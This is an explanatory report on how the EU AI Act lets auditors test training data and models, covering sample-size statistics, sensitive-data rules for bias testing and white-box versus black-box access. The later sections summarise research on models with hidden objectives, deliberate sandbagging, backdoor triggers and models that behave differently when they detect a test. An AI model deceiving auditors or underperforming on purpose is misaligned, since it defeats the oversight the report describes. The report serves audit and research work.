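A provider can have a large test set and still know very little about how well its system works for some of the people in it. Suppose the face-identification company tests its system on 5,000 people, of whom 100 belong to one ethnic minority. The system makes an error for ten of these 100 and for 98 of the other 4,900. The company reports 97.8% overall accuracy.

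The error rate is 10% in the minority and 2% among everyone else, but this gap has little effect on overall accuracy. Overall accuracy would have been 98.0% if the system had made two errors in the minority instead of ten, and 97.6% if it had made 20.

The 10% is uncertain because another 100 people from the same group would probably give a slightly different result. The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of people. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. To reduce the margin to 2 points, the company would need about 865 people from the group. If 50 of the 100 people were women, with the same error rate, the margin for women alone would be about 8 points. Even a system that made no errors among 100 people could have a true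 error rate of up to about 3%.

Annex IV requires the documentation to state accuracy for specific groups as well as overall, so an auditor should find the 10% in the file. If the file also states the size of the group, the auditor can calculate the margin without seeing any data. Access to the data would let the auditor check what the 100 cases are. They might be 100 photographs of only 20 people, in which case the real margin would be much wider than the calculated one. Some of the same people might also appear in the training data, which would make the system look more accurate than it is.

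More access cannot increase the sample from 100 people to 865. If the auditor considers the margin too wide, the provider has to find more people and test again, or the notified body has to run a suitable test itself.

### When there is too much data to read

The hiring tool's provider may hold millions of applications, far more than an auditor can read, but a random sample is enough to estimate how often common faults occur. If an auditor draws 1,000 records at random and checks their labels, the share of wrong labels in the sample will normally be within about 3 percentage points of the share in the whole set, whether the set holds a million records or a billion. The auditor must be able to draw from all of them, because a provider that chose the sample could leave out records that reflect badly on it.

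A small group needs its own sample. If 1% of applicants are over 60, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten of them, so the auditor should also draw several hundred records from that group alone.

Reading a sample does not work for rare faults. If one record in 100,000 has a certain defect, the auditor would have to check about 300,000 records for a 95% chance of finding even one. Software can search the whole set, for example by comparing every test record with every training record to find copies. Running it on the provider's machines is a good use of the remote access that the Act allows. But the auditor must first decide what to search for, so a careful audit would also include reading a sample. A person who reads 1,000 applications may notice a problem that nobody had thought of.

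All this assumes that the provider has the data. If the provider built the tool on a language model bought from another company, most of the training data would belong to that company.

### Bias tests need data that the law protects

Calculating an error rate for an ethnic minority requires knowing who belongs to it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle forbids the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not among them, so the hiring tool's provider can compare the scores of men and women under the ordinary data protection rules. It needs a special exception to compare ethnic groups.

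An AI system can still be unfair after ethnicity is deleted from its data, because other facts can stand in for it. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, gives the example of a government agency that looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home. Its software uses each student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' house. Together these may predict ethnicity, and the agency can only find out whether they do by comparing them with the students' actual ethnicity.

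Van Bekkum adapted the example from a real audit of the Dutch agency that pays student grants. The auditors lacked the sensitive data, so they tested for bias against groups that discrimination law does not specifically protect. Such a test can give a first impression of whether a system is biased, but it cannot show how the system treats a particular ethnic group.

The GDPR allows the use of special categories of personal data with a person's explicit consent, but organisations often cannot obtain valid consent. The AI Act therefore has its own exception, which lets the provider of a high-risk system process these data as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. The Commission had proposed dropping "strictly", but *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) recommended keeping it, and lawmakers did. The opinion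 came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions.

The provider must meet all the conditions in Article 4a(1):

- (a) It could not do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- (b) It limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
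- (c) It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- (d) It does not let "other parties" receive or access the data.
- (e) It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

### Is an auditor an "other party"?

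Point (d) contains no exception for auditors. Read literally, it would prevent a notified body from opening the records it needs to recalculate the error rate for the minority. But it covers only sensitive data that the provider processes under Article 4a, so the notified body could still open the rest of the training data.

For market surveillance authorities, the literal reading is probably wrong. Article 74(12) gives them full access to the data sets, and it would be odd if that right did not apply when they wanted to check for ethnic discrimination.

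A notified body that is a private company has a weaker case. It could argue that its assessors are "authorised persons" under point (c) because they have a duty of confidentiality. But if any outsider with such a duty qualified, point (d) would forbid very little. The provider might also keep the ethnicity labels in a separate file, use them only to look for bias, and claim that the file is not a training, validation or testing data set.

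These conclusions are inferences from the wording, and no data protection authority appears to have confirmed or rejected them. In their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS call for narrow exceptions to the ban on processing sensitive data, but their discussion of bias testing does not mention auditors. They stress that data protection authorities have the primary role in supervising the use of Article 4a. For the police system, the data protection authority may also be the one that audits the AI. For the hiring tool, a market surveillance authority may need to settle the matter with a separate data protection authority.

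In June, *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) reported that the Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act that would cover bias detection and could be final by the end of the year. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), an overview last updated in late October, still lists bias testing among the points where the two laws meet. A second, wider Digital Omnibus, then still in the legislative process, could also change how the two laws fit together.

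Until someone settles the question, an auditor can avoid it by writing the test and having the provider run it on the provider's own machines. Nobody outside the company would open a sensitive record, because only totals, such as ten errors among 100 people, would leave the company. But the auditor would have to trust the provider's group labels, and totals for very small groups could still identify someone.

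The auditor might prefer to collect its own data. Article 4a covers only providers and deployers, so a notified body would need another legal basis, such as the explicit consent of volunteers. This could work for face identification, where volunteers can walk past a station camera. It would be harder for a hiring tool, because the data would also need to include realistic careers.

### What evidence survives deletion

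Under point (e), the ethnicity data may still exist when a notified body assesses the face-identification system before sale, but they will probably be gone when a market surveillance authority investigates two years later. The authority could still have the 5,000 test photographs and the record of 108 errors, but it could no longer tell which ten errors concerned the minority. Officials could sort the photographs by apparent ethnicity, but that would create new sensitive data and might not match the original groups.

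The provider can keep other evidence, such as the totals for each group, the code that produced them, and the versions of the model from before and after the correction. Article 4a requires documentation of who had access and why the processing was necessary. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's compliance and software teams to develop a checklist for hiring systems. The checklist covers deletion logs, retention periods and the recorded reasons why the processing was strictly necessary. With such records, an auditor can establish that the provider ran a test, what result it reported and when it deleted the data, but not that the result was correct.

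The best remedy would be for an outsider to observe the test before the provider deletes anything. Under Annex VII, a provider could set a retention period that lasts until the notified body has finished, although point (e) would still require earlier deletion if the provider had already corrected the bias. The hiring tool's provider has no assessor to wait for, so if it deletes its ethnicity data before the sale, its own report may be the only evidence that it compared ethnic groups.

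### The draft standards on data and bias

Harmonised standards could settle some of these questions, such as how large a group in a test set must be. CEN and CENELEC are writing two standards, prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of data sets and prEN 18283 on managing bias. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, listed both as under development in July 2026, and neither had appeared by October.

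The data set standard is meant to define metrics and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to the project description on *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN. A common way to measure representativeness would make providers' reports easier to compare. But the description includes no commitment to set minimum values that data would have to meet.

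Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for the draft standard, outlined its June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The draft had separate chapters on raw data and annotations, each with a part on deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples. It also covered the independence of testing data, which bears on the risk that the same people appear in training and testing. Davenport asked how anyone could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary", and said help would be welcome. The people writing the standard were thus unsure how to turn the conditions for using sensitive data into technical instructions.

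Work on the drafts has since continued under a tighter timetable, with strict time limits for dealing with comments (European Trade Union Confederation, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Meanwhile, providers can use published international standards, including the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality and ISO/IEC TS 12791 on unwanted bias. Following them may persuade an auditor, but it does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies with Article 10.

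### What happens if the data fail

Under point 4.6 of Annex VII, a provider whose training data fail the notified body's assessment must retrain the system before applying again. The refusal must explain specifically what is wrong with the data. Article 43(3) also applies the retraining rule to products under Section A of Annex I.

Suppose the face-identification model made more errors for the minority because its training data contained few of their faces. Under the rule, the company would have to improve the data and retrain the model before applying again. It could not rely on cheaper repairs, such as raising the score at which the software reports a match or warning police officers to be careful. The new model might behave differently for everyone else, so the old test results would no longer be good evidence. If the company had already deleted its ethnicity data, it would have to collect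 it again to find out whether the retraining had worked.

The wording covers only data "used to train" the system. A test set with too few people from a minority is a different fault, because the model may work well for them but nobody has measured this properly. It makes sense to run a larger test, which the notified body can demand under point 4.4, and to retrain only if that test reveals a problem caused by the training data.

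Annex VI has no rule on retraining. If the hiring tool's provider discovers that its training data undervalue women, it must fix the problem before declaring that the tool complies, but it can choose how. It could retrain the model, adjust the scores the model gives women, or decide that the data are good enough. A market surveillance authority can challenge that choice later, but by then recruiters may have used the tool to rank thousands of applicants.

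## When may an auditor open the model, and what does that reveal that testing does not?

An auditor cannot tell how a finished system behaves from its training data alone. Two companies could train hiring tools on the same applications and get models that treat women differently, because the result also depends on the model's design, the training settings and the random numbers training starts from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) concludes that an auditor needs access to the trained model itself. The auditor can test the model from outside, by sending in CVs and recording the scores, or open it and study the calculations that produce the scores. The AI Act lets auditors test fairly freely but makes opening the model a last resort.

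### Tests first, parameters last

An assessor of the face-identification system would start with the documents, data and tests that Annex VII provides for. Point 4.4 allows the assessor to demand tests from the provider and to run its own. Point 4.5, in the European Commission's online edition, adds access to the "training and trained models", including their relevant parameters.

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. The assessor may ask for them only if it needs them to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found those means insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and intellectual property and trade secret laws still apply.

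Market surveillance authorities face a similar test for source code. Under Article 74(13), in the European Commission's edition, they must make a reasoned request and have a real need for the code. Checks based on the provider's data and documentation must also "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". The "or" makes this threshold slightly lower than Annex VII's, where the assessor must show both. An authority that finds the provider's test data plainly inadequate could ask for the code without trying every other check first.

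Since the hiring tool has no notified body, the AI Act gives nobody an explicit right to see its parameters.

### Code without parameters, and parameters without code

Source code, the text that programmers write, determines what ordinary software does, but much of a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from its parameters. The hiring tool's code might only turn a CV into numbers, multiply them by the parameters and add up the results. An authority reading that code could learn whether someone has written in a bonus for graduates of certain universities, but not whether the model subtracts two points or 20 for a career break, because engineers normally keep the parameters in a separate file.

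A notified body has the opposite problem, because Point 4.5 names the model and its parameters but not the source code, and parameters are useless without code to run them. The body could reasonably argue that a "model" includes the code needed to run it. An authority would find it harder to argue that "source code" includes parameters, since lawmakers used a separate word for them in Annex VII.

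The Act also does not specify what "access" allows an auditor to do. An auditor might want to record the model's intermediate calculations, alter them or retrain a copy, but a provider might only let the auditor look at the file. The phrase "training models" is also unclear. It may mean the versions that a company saves during training, which would help an auditor find out when a bias appeared.

Authorities may also be able to use their powers under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products, which Article 74 of the AI Act leaves intact. Article 14 of that regulation lets them demand technical information, including access to embedded software where they need it to assess compliance. It also lets them acquire product samples, even under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer them to work out how they function. The AI Act also lets them use this sampling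 power remotely.

These powers suit physical products best. If the face-identification company sold a camera with the model inside, an authority could buy one and try to extract the parameters in a laboratory. The hiring tool runs on its provider's servers, so an authority that bought a subscription would get only what every customer gets. It could submit thousands of CVs and use the scores to build an approximate copy of the scoring rule, but it would not have the model itself. It could also demand the parameters as technical information. The conditions in Article 74(13) cover only source code, so the provider could not easily use them to refuse, though it could object that the demand was disproportionate. No court appears to have decided the point.

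### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access that later research has mostly adopted. The examples in the table apply these levels to the hiring tool.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could do with the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of its choice | Send in the same CV under a man's and a woman's name |
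| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | See how close a rejected applicant came to the next category |
| White-box | Parameters, intermediate calculations and the ability to retrain | Check whether the model infers an applicant's sex from a CV that does not state it |
| Outside-the-box | Data, source code, design records and internal test results | Learn that an earlier version scored women lower, and what the engineers did about it |

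By this classification, Article 74 gives authorities extensive outside-the-box access but no express white-box access. Annex VII gives notified bodies white-box access as a last resort.

An auditor with white-box access can read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for an input. The auditor can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to guess an applicant's sex from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about sex, though the model may not use it in the score. To find out, the auditor can steer the model by shifting its activations in the direction that corresponds to "female" or "male" and check whether the score changes.

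Gradients show how much an output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For the face-identification system, they let an auditor calculate which small change to a photograph would turn a non-match into a match. With black-box access, the auditor would have to find that change by trial and error. An auditor can also train a copy of the model on a few more examples to see whether this brings out abilities that ordinary tests missed. The auditor can do most of this work on the provider's machines, without taking the parameters away.

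### How much testing it takes to find a gap

Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. The crash shows how that particular car behaves, and the tester does not need to know how the engine works. The same test works on a competitor's model or next year's version, and the company reveals few trade secrets. The method works better on software than on people, because a recruiter who knew about an audit could hide a preference for men and would not patiently judge thousands of invented applications.

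Suppose that recruiters normally interview applicants who score above 70, and that the tool gives such a score to 20% of men and 16% of women. Before testing for this gap, an auditor chooses two error rates. With 5% significance, it will wrongly report a gap in 5% of audits where none exists. With 80% power, it will detect the real gap in 80% of audits. The number of applications it needs from each group is approximately:

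n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen error rates. The auditor therefore needs 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1344)/0.0016, or about 1,440 men and 1,440 women. If the tool selected 18% of women instead of 16%, the auditor would need about 6,000 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample. An auditor who tested only 300 per group would miss the original gap about three times in four.

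An auditor needs far fewer cases when testing pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. Suppose the woman's name pushes 5% of the CVs below 70 and lifts 1% above it. The net gap is again four percentage points, but about 290 pairs are enough because both versions describe the same career. However, this test measures only the effect of the name. If the tool deducts points for career breaks, both versions lose the same number of points and the test shows no gap, even though more women than men have taken breaks. An auditor therefore needs realistic samples of applicants as well as pairs.

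A test that is too small can also benefit the company. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor keeps a starting assumption until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If the auditor assumes that the system complies, it passes when data is lacking, so the company gains by supplying little. If the auditor assumes that the system does not comply, the company has to supply enough evidence to prove that it does. A conformity assessment is closer to the second approach, because the provider must demonstrate compliance. An authority that wants to penalise a provider after the sale must normally prove the breach.

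Even a very large test can show only that the gap is probably smaller than some limit, and the Act does not set that limit. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, expect the future standard on accuracy to describe how to choose and justify a measure, while leaving the acceptable level largely to providers and then to authorities. Their example is an app that claims 99.8% accuracy at detecting melanoma, a skin cancer so rare that an app which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Opening the model would not help set an acceptable level, because its parameters contain no information about how many missed cancers society should accept.

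### What a pass leaves open

Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave on every other input unless the auditor makes further assumptions. One useful assumption is that future applicants will resemble the test sample. If the hiring tool makes no serious errors on 3,000 randomly chosen applications, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors on similar applications is below about 0.1%.

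Testing protects unusual applicants much less. Even if the tool used only 30 yes-or-no facts about each person, there would be more than a billion possible combinations, and a million tests would cover less than 0.1% of them. Deliberate manipulation is even harder to find. Someone who tampered with the training data might have taught the tool to give a top score to any CV containing a certain odd phrase. Researchers call this a backdoor, and an auditor who does not know the phrase will almost certainly never type it.

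An auditor also has to know that the system it tested is the one customers use. A provider could connect the auditor to a more cautious version or, if the provider knew the test CVs in advance, adjust the outputs for those CVs without fixing the fault. The two systems can also differ without any intent to deceive, for example if the provider updates the model between the test and the sale.

Some language models behave differently when an input looks like a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that a clean test record is therefore no longer strong evidence that a model is safe. It proposes using probes to check whether a model's activations distinguish tests from real use. Finding such a difference would not prove that the model misbehaves outside tests, but it would give the auditor a reason to distrust good test results.

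Several checks against substitution need little or no access to the model's internals. An authority can buy the product under a cover identity and repeat the test. An auditor can run real applications from a deployer's logs through the test version and see whether the scores match. The auditor can also ask for a fingerprint of the parameter file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the version in use. The auditor can trust that comparison only if it can watch someone calculate the fingerprint on the servers that customers use.

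### Do auditors with deeper access find more?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing can reveal failures but offers little evidence that there are none. For example, a chatbot might tailor its answers to a user's politics, and a black-box tester could only collect conversations and look for signs of this. A probe's failure to tell conservative from liberal users by the model's activations would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit. They accept that it is sometimes not enough, since it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, but they think auditors seldom need access to everything.

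Both papers favour giving auditors more than black-box access in some cases. They disagree mainly about how often the extra access is worth its cost and risk. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments relevant to this question.

#### Models that score people from a few facts

The closest evidence for a tool like the hiring system comes from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict patients' outcomes from 25 facts such as age and blood pressure. They then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk with no medical reason. An AI auditor, GPT-6 Astra, examined each of the 32 models three times, but could only send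 in invented patients and read the predictions.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, the one with the smallest reversed effect. Liu and Yang also asked the auditor to write formulas that imitated two models without planted flaws. When it had the parameters, its formulas reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 94.7% when it had only queries. Their earlier study of simulated medical networks, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), found that AI auditors did as well without seeing the parameters.

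This suggests that testing can reveal a lot about models with a short list of inputs. But the planted flaws were large, and the instructions told the auditor which three kinds of problem to look for. The auditor also flagged many minor problems. Of the reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check they had fixed in advance, mostly because the effect was real but small. A simple script written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws.

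#### Language models that hide something

Language models accept any text, so there is far more to test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use to train such models, and not to admit it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). The fourth could only query the model, while the other three also had its parameters and training data.

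That result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it does not show which kind of access helped. The three teams might have succeeded with the training data alone. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. The game included no problem-free models, so it could not test whether teams would raise false alarms.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the search many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave the agent one additional tool at a time. The agent succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

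| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| A tool that generated many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A tool that generated many half-written answers for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| A white-box tool that steered the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly against confessing. The steered models often produced false confessions, which led the agent to investigate faults they did not have.

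This result partly reflects the ability of the investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. In some runs a white-box tool displayed the right clue, but the agent failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such tools.

Two other experiments gave similar results. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One had learned the user's sex and adapted its advice to it. Reading the activations helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is" and letting it continue worked better. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), an auditor searched 108 models for tampering and had to identify the affected task from 141 candidates.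 A method based on output probabilities placed the right task in its top three for 66 models, while two methods based on internal states did so for 29 and 25. Internal signals worked every time only when the auditor could compare the suspect model with untampered models trained in the same way, which a real auditor would rarely have.

However, the "black-box" auditors in these experiments had more access than a normal customer gets. They could write the beginning of the model's answer, switch off the chat format or read probabilities, which Casper and colleagues would class as grey-box access. The supermarket chain can only upload a CV and receive a score. If its hiring tool contained a language model, an auditor would need a special interface to use the most successful methods. A notified body could try to obtain that interface under point 4.4, long before it asked for parameters.

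#### When the internals gave the first warning

Evidence from credit scoring is more favourable to white-box access. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) reports tests in which language models rated 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. The standard black-box test described each applicant as male or female and compared the answers. For one model, Llama 3.1, the average probability of a "bad" rating differed by only 0.7 percentage points, which seems to suggest little gender bias.

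The researchers then removed the applicant's sex from the text and steered the model's activations between "male" and "female". This indicated a 5.1-point gap that disadvantaged men. To find out whether the gap could affect real applicants, they ran a different black-box test, with first names instead of a stated sex. It confirmed the bias, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the names. The gap was 4.3 points with names that parents give almost exclusively to boys or to girls, and fell to 1.3 points when slightly less one-sided names were included.

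Their results for criminal cases are less clear. They asked a language model specialised in law to decide whether to convict a defendant based on a short statement. Steering the model towards "black" raised the conviction rate by 20 percentage points with one set of source texts and by 5 with another. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted black defendants less often than white ones, by 15 percentage points. An auditor could conclude that race affects this model's answers, but could not be confident whether being black would help or hurt a real defendant.

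An auditor can also have access to a model's parameters and still reach the wrong answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five language models, some of which deliberately did badly in tests, and a second team had to identify which ones did. With 160 working hours and access to the models' internals, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. When it could also retrain the models, it got two right. The internal signals correctly pointed to one underperforming model but also produced false alarms. This was an unusually hard case, because the first team had built its models to fool the second.

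### Must the other means fail first?

The last-resort rule limits how many people see a model's parameters. A leak could let a competitor copy the product or help an attacker find its weaknesses. Most of the experiments also suggest that an auditor with good query access often loses little by not seeing the parameters. Casper and colleagues report that Google made a stronger claim when it lobbied on the draft Act in 2021, arguing that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

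Much of what an auditor has to establish is how the system behaves, which testing measures directly. An auditor can measure the face-identification system's error rate for an ethnic minority without opening the model. Of the seven checks on robustness and safety that Buscemi and colleagues derived from the Act, only one is aimed at the model itself. It tests whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and an auditor can check that from outputs too, if the system reports its confidence.

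The credit-scoring experiment shows the weakness of the rule. A notified body that ran only the standard test would see a gap of 0.7 points, which would not suggest that the test was insufficient, so the body would have no obvious grounds for a request under point 4.5. If it asked anyway, the provider could correctly reply that it had not exhausted other means, because a test with first names was still available. But Cyberey and colleagues built that test to check a suspicion they had formed by examining the model's internals. A body that may look inside only after its tests have visibly failed can therefore miss the faults that those tests were badly designed to find.

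The wording leaves some room to avoid this, because point 4.5 requires that the other means be insufficient to verify conformity, not that they uncover a fault. An assessor could explain that no practical number of test inputs can rule out a backdoor, or that a probe is the only way to learn whether a language model distinguishes tests from real use. A small sample would be a poor reason for opening the model, because the obvious remedy is a bigger sample. No court has interpreted the provision, and a provider could still dispute whether an imperfect white-box method is "necessary".

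Under this rule, an assessor that must first exhaust the alternatives may have only a few days before launch to study the model's parameters. Taylor and colleagues' investigators had far longer and still struggled. A provider in a hurry may prefer to open the model early rather than risk losing the certificate. The authority that supervises the hiring tool, by contrast, gets involved only after the sale and has no certificate to withhold.

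For a hiring tool that scores applicants from a few dozen facts, the rule probably weakens the audit little, provided that the auditor can run as many tests as it wants. For a system built on a language model, it would make more sense for the auditor to examine the internals early to decide which tests to run, and then confirm any suspicion with outside tests. Point 4.4 may already allow something close to this. It lets a notified body require the provider to carry out further tests, and does not limit these to black-box tests. As with bias tests on sensitive data, the body could design a steering experiment and have the provider's engineers run it, perhaps with an assessor watching.

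## What if the system is built on another company's model?

A provider can run an auditor's experiments only if it has the model. Suppose the software company behind the hiring tool replaces its own scoring model with a large AI developer's general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks. The tool now sends each CV over the internet to the developer's servers, with instructions on how to score it, and gets back a number. The supermarket chain's recruiters see the same kind of sorted list as before.

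The software company still has to show that the tool meets the requirements, but it has neither the model's parameters nor its training data. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act regulates the model and the system separately. The model's developer has duties as a model provider, but it does not have to show that the hiring tool ranks applicants fairly.

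It is unclear how far Article 10 covers the developer's training data. The article requires adequate data for systems that use trained models, which suggests that the developer's data is covered. The software company could argue that it trained nothing, so the rules should cover only its test data, as they do for systems that involve no training. That reading is probably wrong, because it would let a provider avoid most of the data rules by buying a model. But under the stricter reading, the provider would need evidence that it does not have.

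The Act contains several ways to get evidence from the developer:

| Provision | Who can use it | What it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25(4) | The provider of a high-risk system | The information and technical access agreed in a contract |
| Article 25(2) | A company that becomes the new provider of someone else's system | Documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing |
| Article 53 | Companies that build systems on the model | A standard set of documents |
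| Article 75(3) | A market surveillance authority | Information that the AI Office considers relevant |
| Articles 91 and 92 | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents and access to the model itself |

None of these provisions gives a notified body direct access to the developer. If the face-identification company bought its model, the notified body would depend on what the company could obtain from the developer, and could refuse the certificate if that was not enough.

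### A contract with the developer

Article 25(4) (European Commission, *Article 25*) requires the provider and its supplier to specify in writing the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The Omnibus added AI models to the supplies the rule names. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a think tank report from June 2026, already counted models as components under the old wording.

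A useful contract for the hiring tool would require the developer to keep a fixed version of the model available, give notice before any change and share its own bias tests. It would also let an authority send thousands of test CVs without hitting the usual limits. Article 25(4) does not specifically require any of these terms or provide for what happens if the two companies cannot agree. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 88 Written agreement on the provision of information*, suppliers should help without compromising their trade secrets, so a developer would probably resist handing over training data.

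The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, which could help small companies with little bargaining power. It had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote their study of hiring systems. They point to existing alternatives, including model clauses for public bodies that buy AI.

The Omnibus also added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the offences listed in Article 99(4). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and mid-sized companies, whichever is lower). Since Article 25(4) binds both parties, an authority could fine both the software company and the developer if they had no agreement. A vague agreement would be harder to penalise than a missing one. For the hiring tool, these duties start in December 2027 with the other high-risk rules.

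### Turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one

If the software company had bought a finished system, such as an office chatbot, and turned it into a hiring tool, Article 25(2) would apply. The company would then become the system's provider, as it would if it rebranded or substantially modified a high-risk system. The original provider loses that role for that system but must help the new provider. Since July 2026, the text has specified that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

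The original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The Commission's draft guidelines give it another reason to specify this. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), they treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its documents consistently exclude high-risk uses.

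A chatbot company that excludes hiring everywhere will therefore usually have no duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. If it does not exclude hiring, its chatbot may already be high-risk, in which case the company itself has the full duties of a provider. So the duty to help has little effect when customers repurpose general-purpose chatbots. It should matter more when a company rebrands or modifies a system that was already high-risk, because the exclusion makes no sense there.

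The exclusion does not apply to Article 25(4), so a model developer cannot use it to avoid a written agreement. But the developer could forbid hiring uses in its terms of service. The software company would then break its contract by building the tool, and would have a weak case for demanding help with the audit.

### The documents that developers already owe

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a developer to give companies that plan to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The article already applies, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

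The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation, which include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, and the type and origin of its data. The list does not include test results or error rates for different groups. The software company might learn that the developer trained the model on filtered web pages and licensed books, but not that the model tends to mark down applicants with career breaks.

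Authorities can request a fuller file covering the training process, the main design choices and the results of the developer's evaluations. Punzi and colleagues argue that companies building high-risk systems need this kind of detail too. They find that the EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers largely leaves these companies without it.

The software company can reasonably argue for more information, because Annex XII sets only a minimum and Article 53 also requires the developer to provide information that enables the company to comply. If the company cannot assess the tool's accuracy without the developer's results for different languages, it could claim that the developer must share them. The developer could still object that the results are trade secrets.

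If the developer refuses, the software company can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks for reasons, sufficient information and, where possible, supporting evidence, and does not accept anonymous complaints. The channel covers only the rules for models, so the company cannot use it to complain that the developer will not sign an agreement under Article 25(4).

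### What authorities can obtain

A market surveillance authority may be unable to finish investigating the hiring tool because it cannot get information about the model. Under Article 75(3) (European Commission, *Article 75*), the authority must first make all appropriate efforts to obtain the information. It can then send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must enforce access and, within 30 days, supply the information it considers relevant. The provision does not clearly entitle the authority's own staff to test or open the model.

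The Commission has stronger powers over the developer. Article 91 lets it demand the developer's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if the office is investigating systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most advanced models may pose. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the EU member states.

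The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission order access to the parameters, the source code and the servers that host the model for such an evaluation. The Commission may demand all the access that the developer's employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. It may also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot see which tests the evaluators run.

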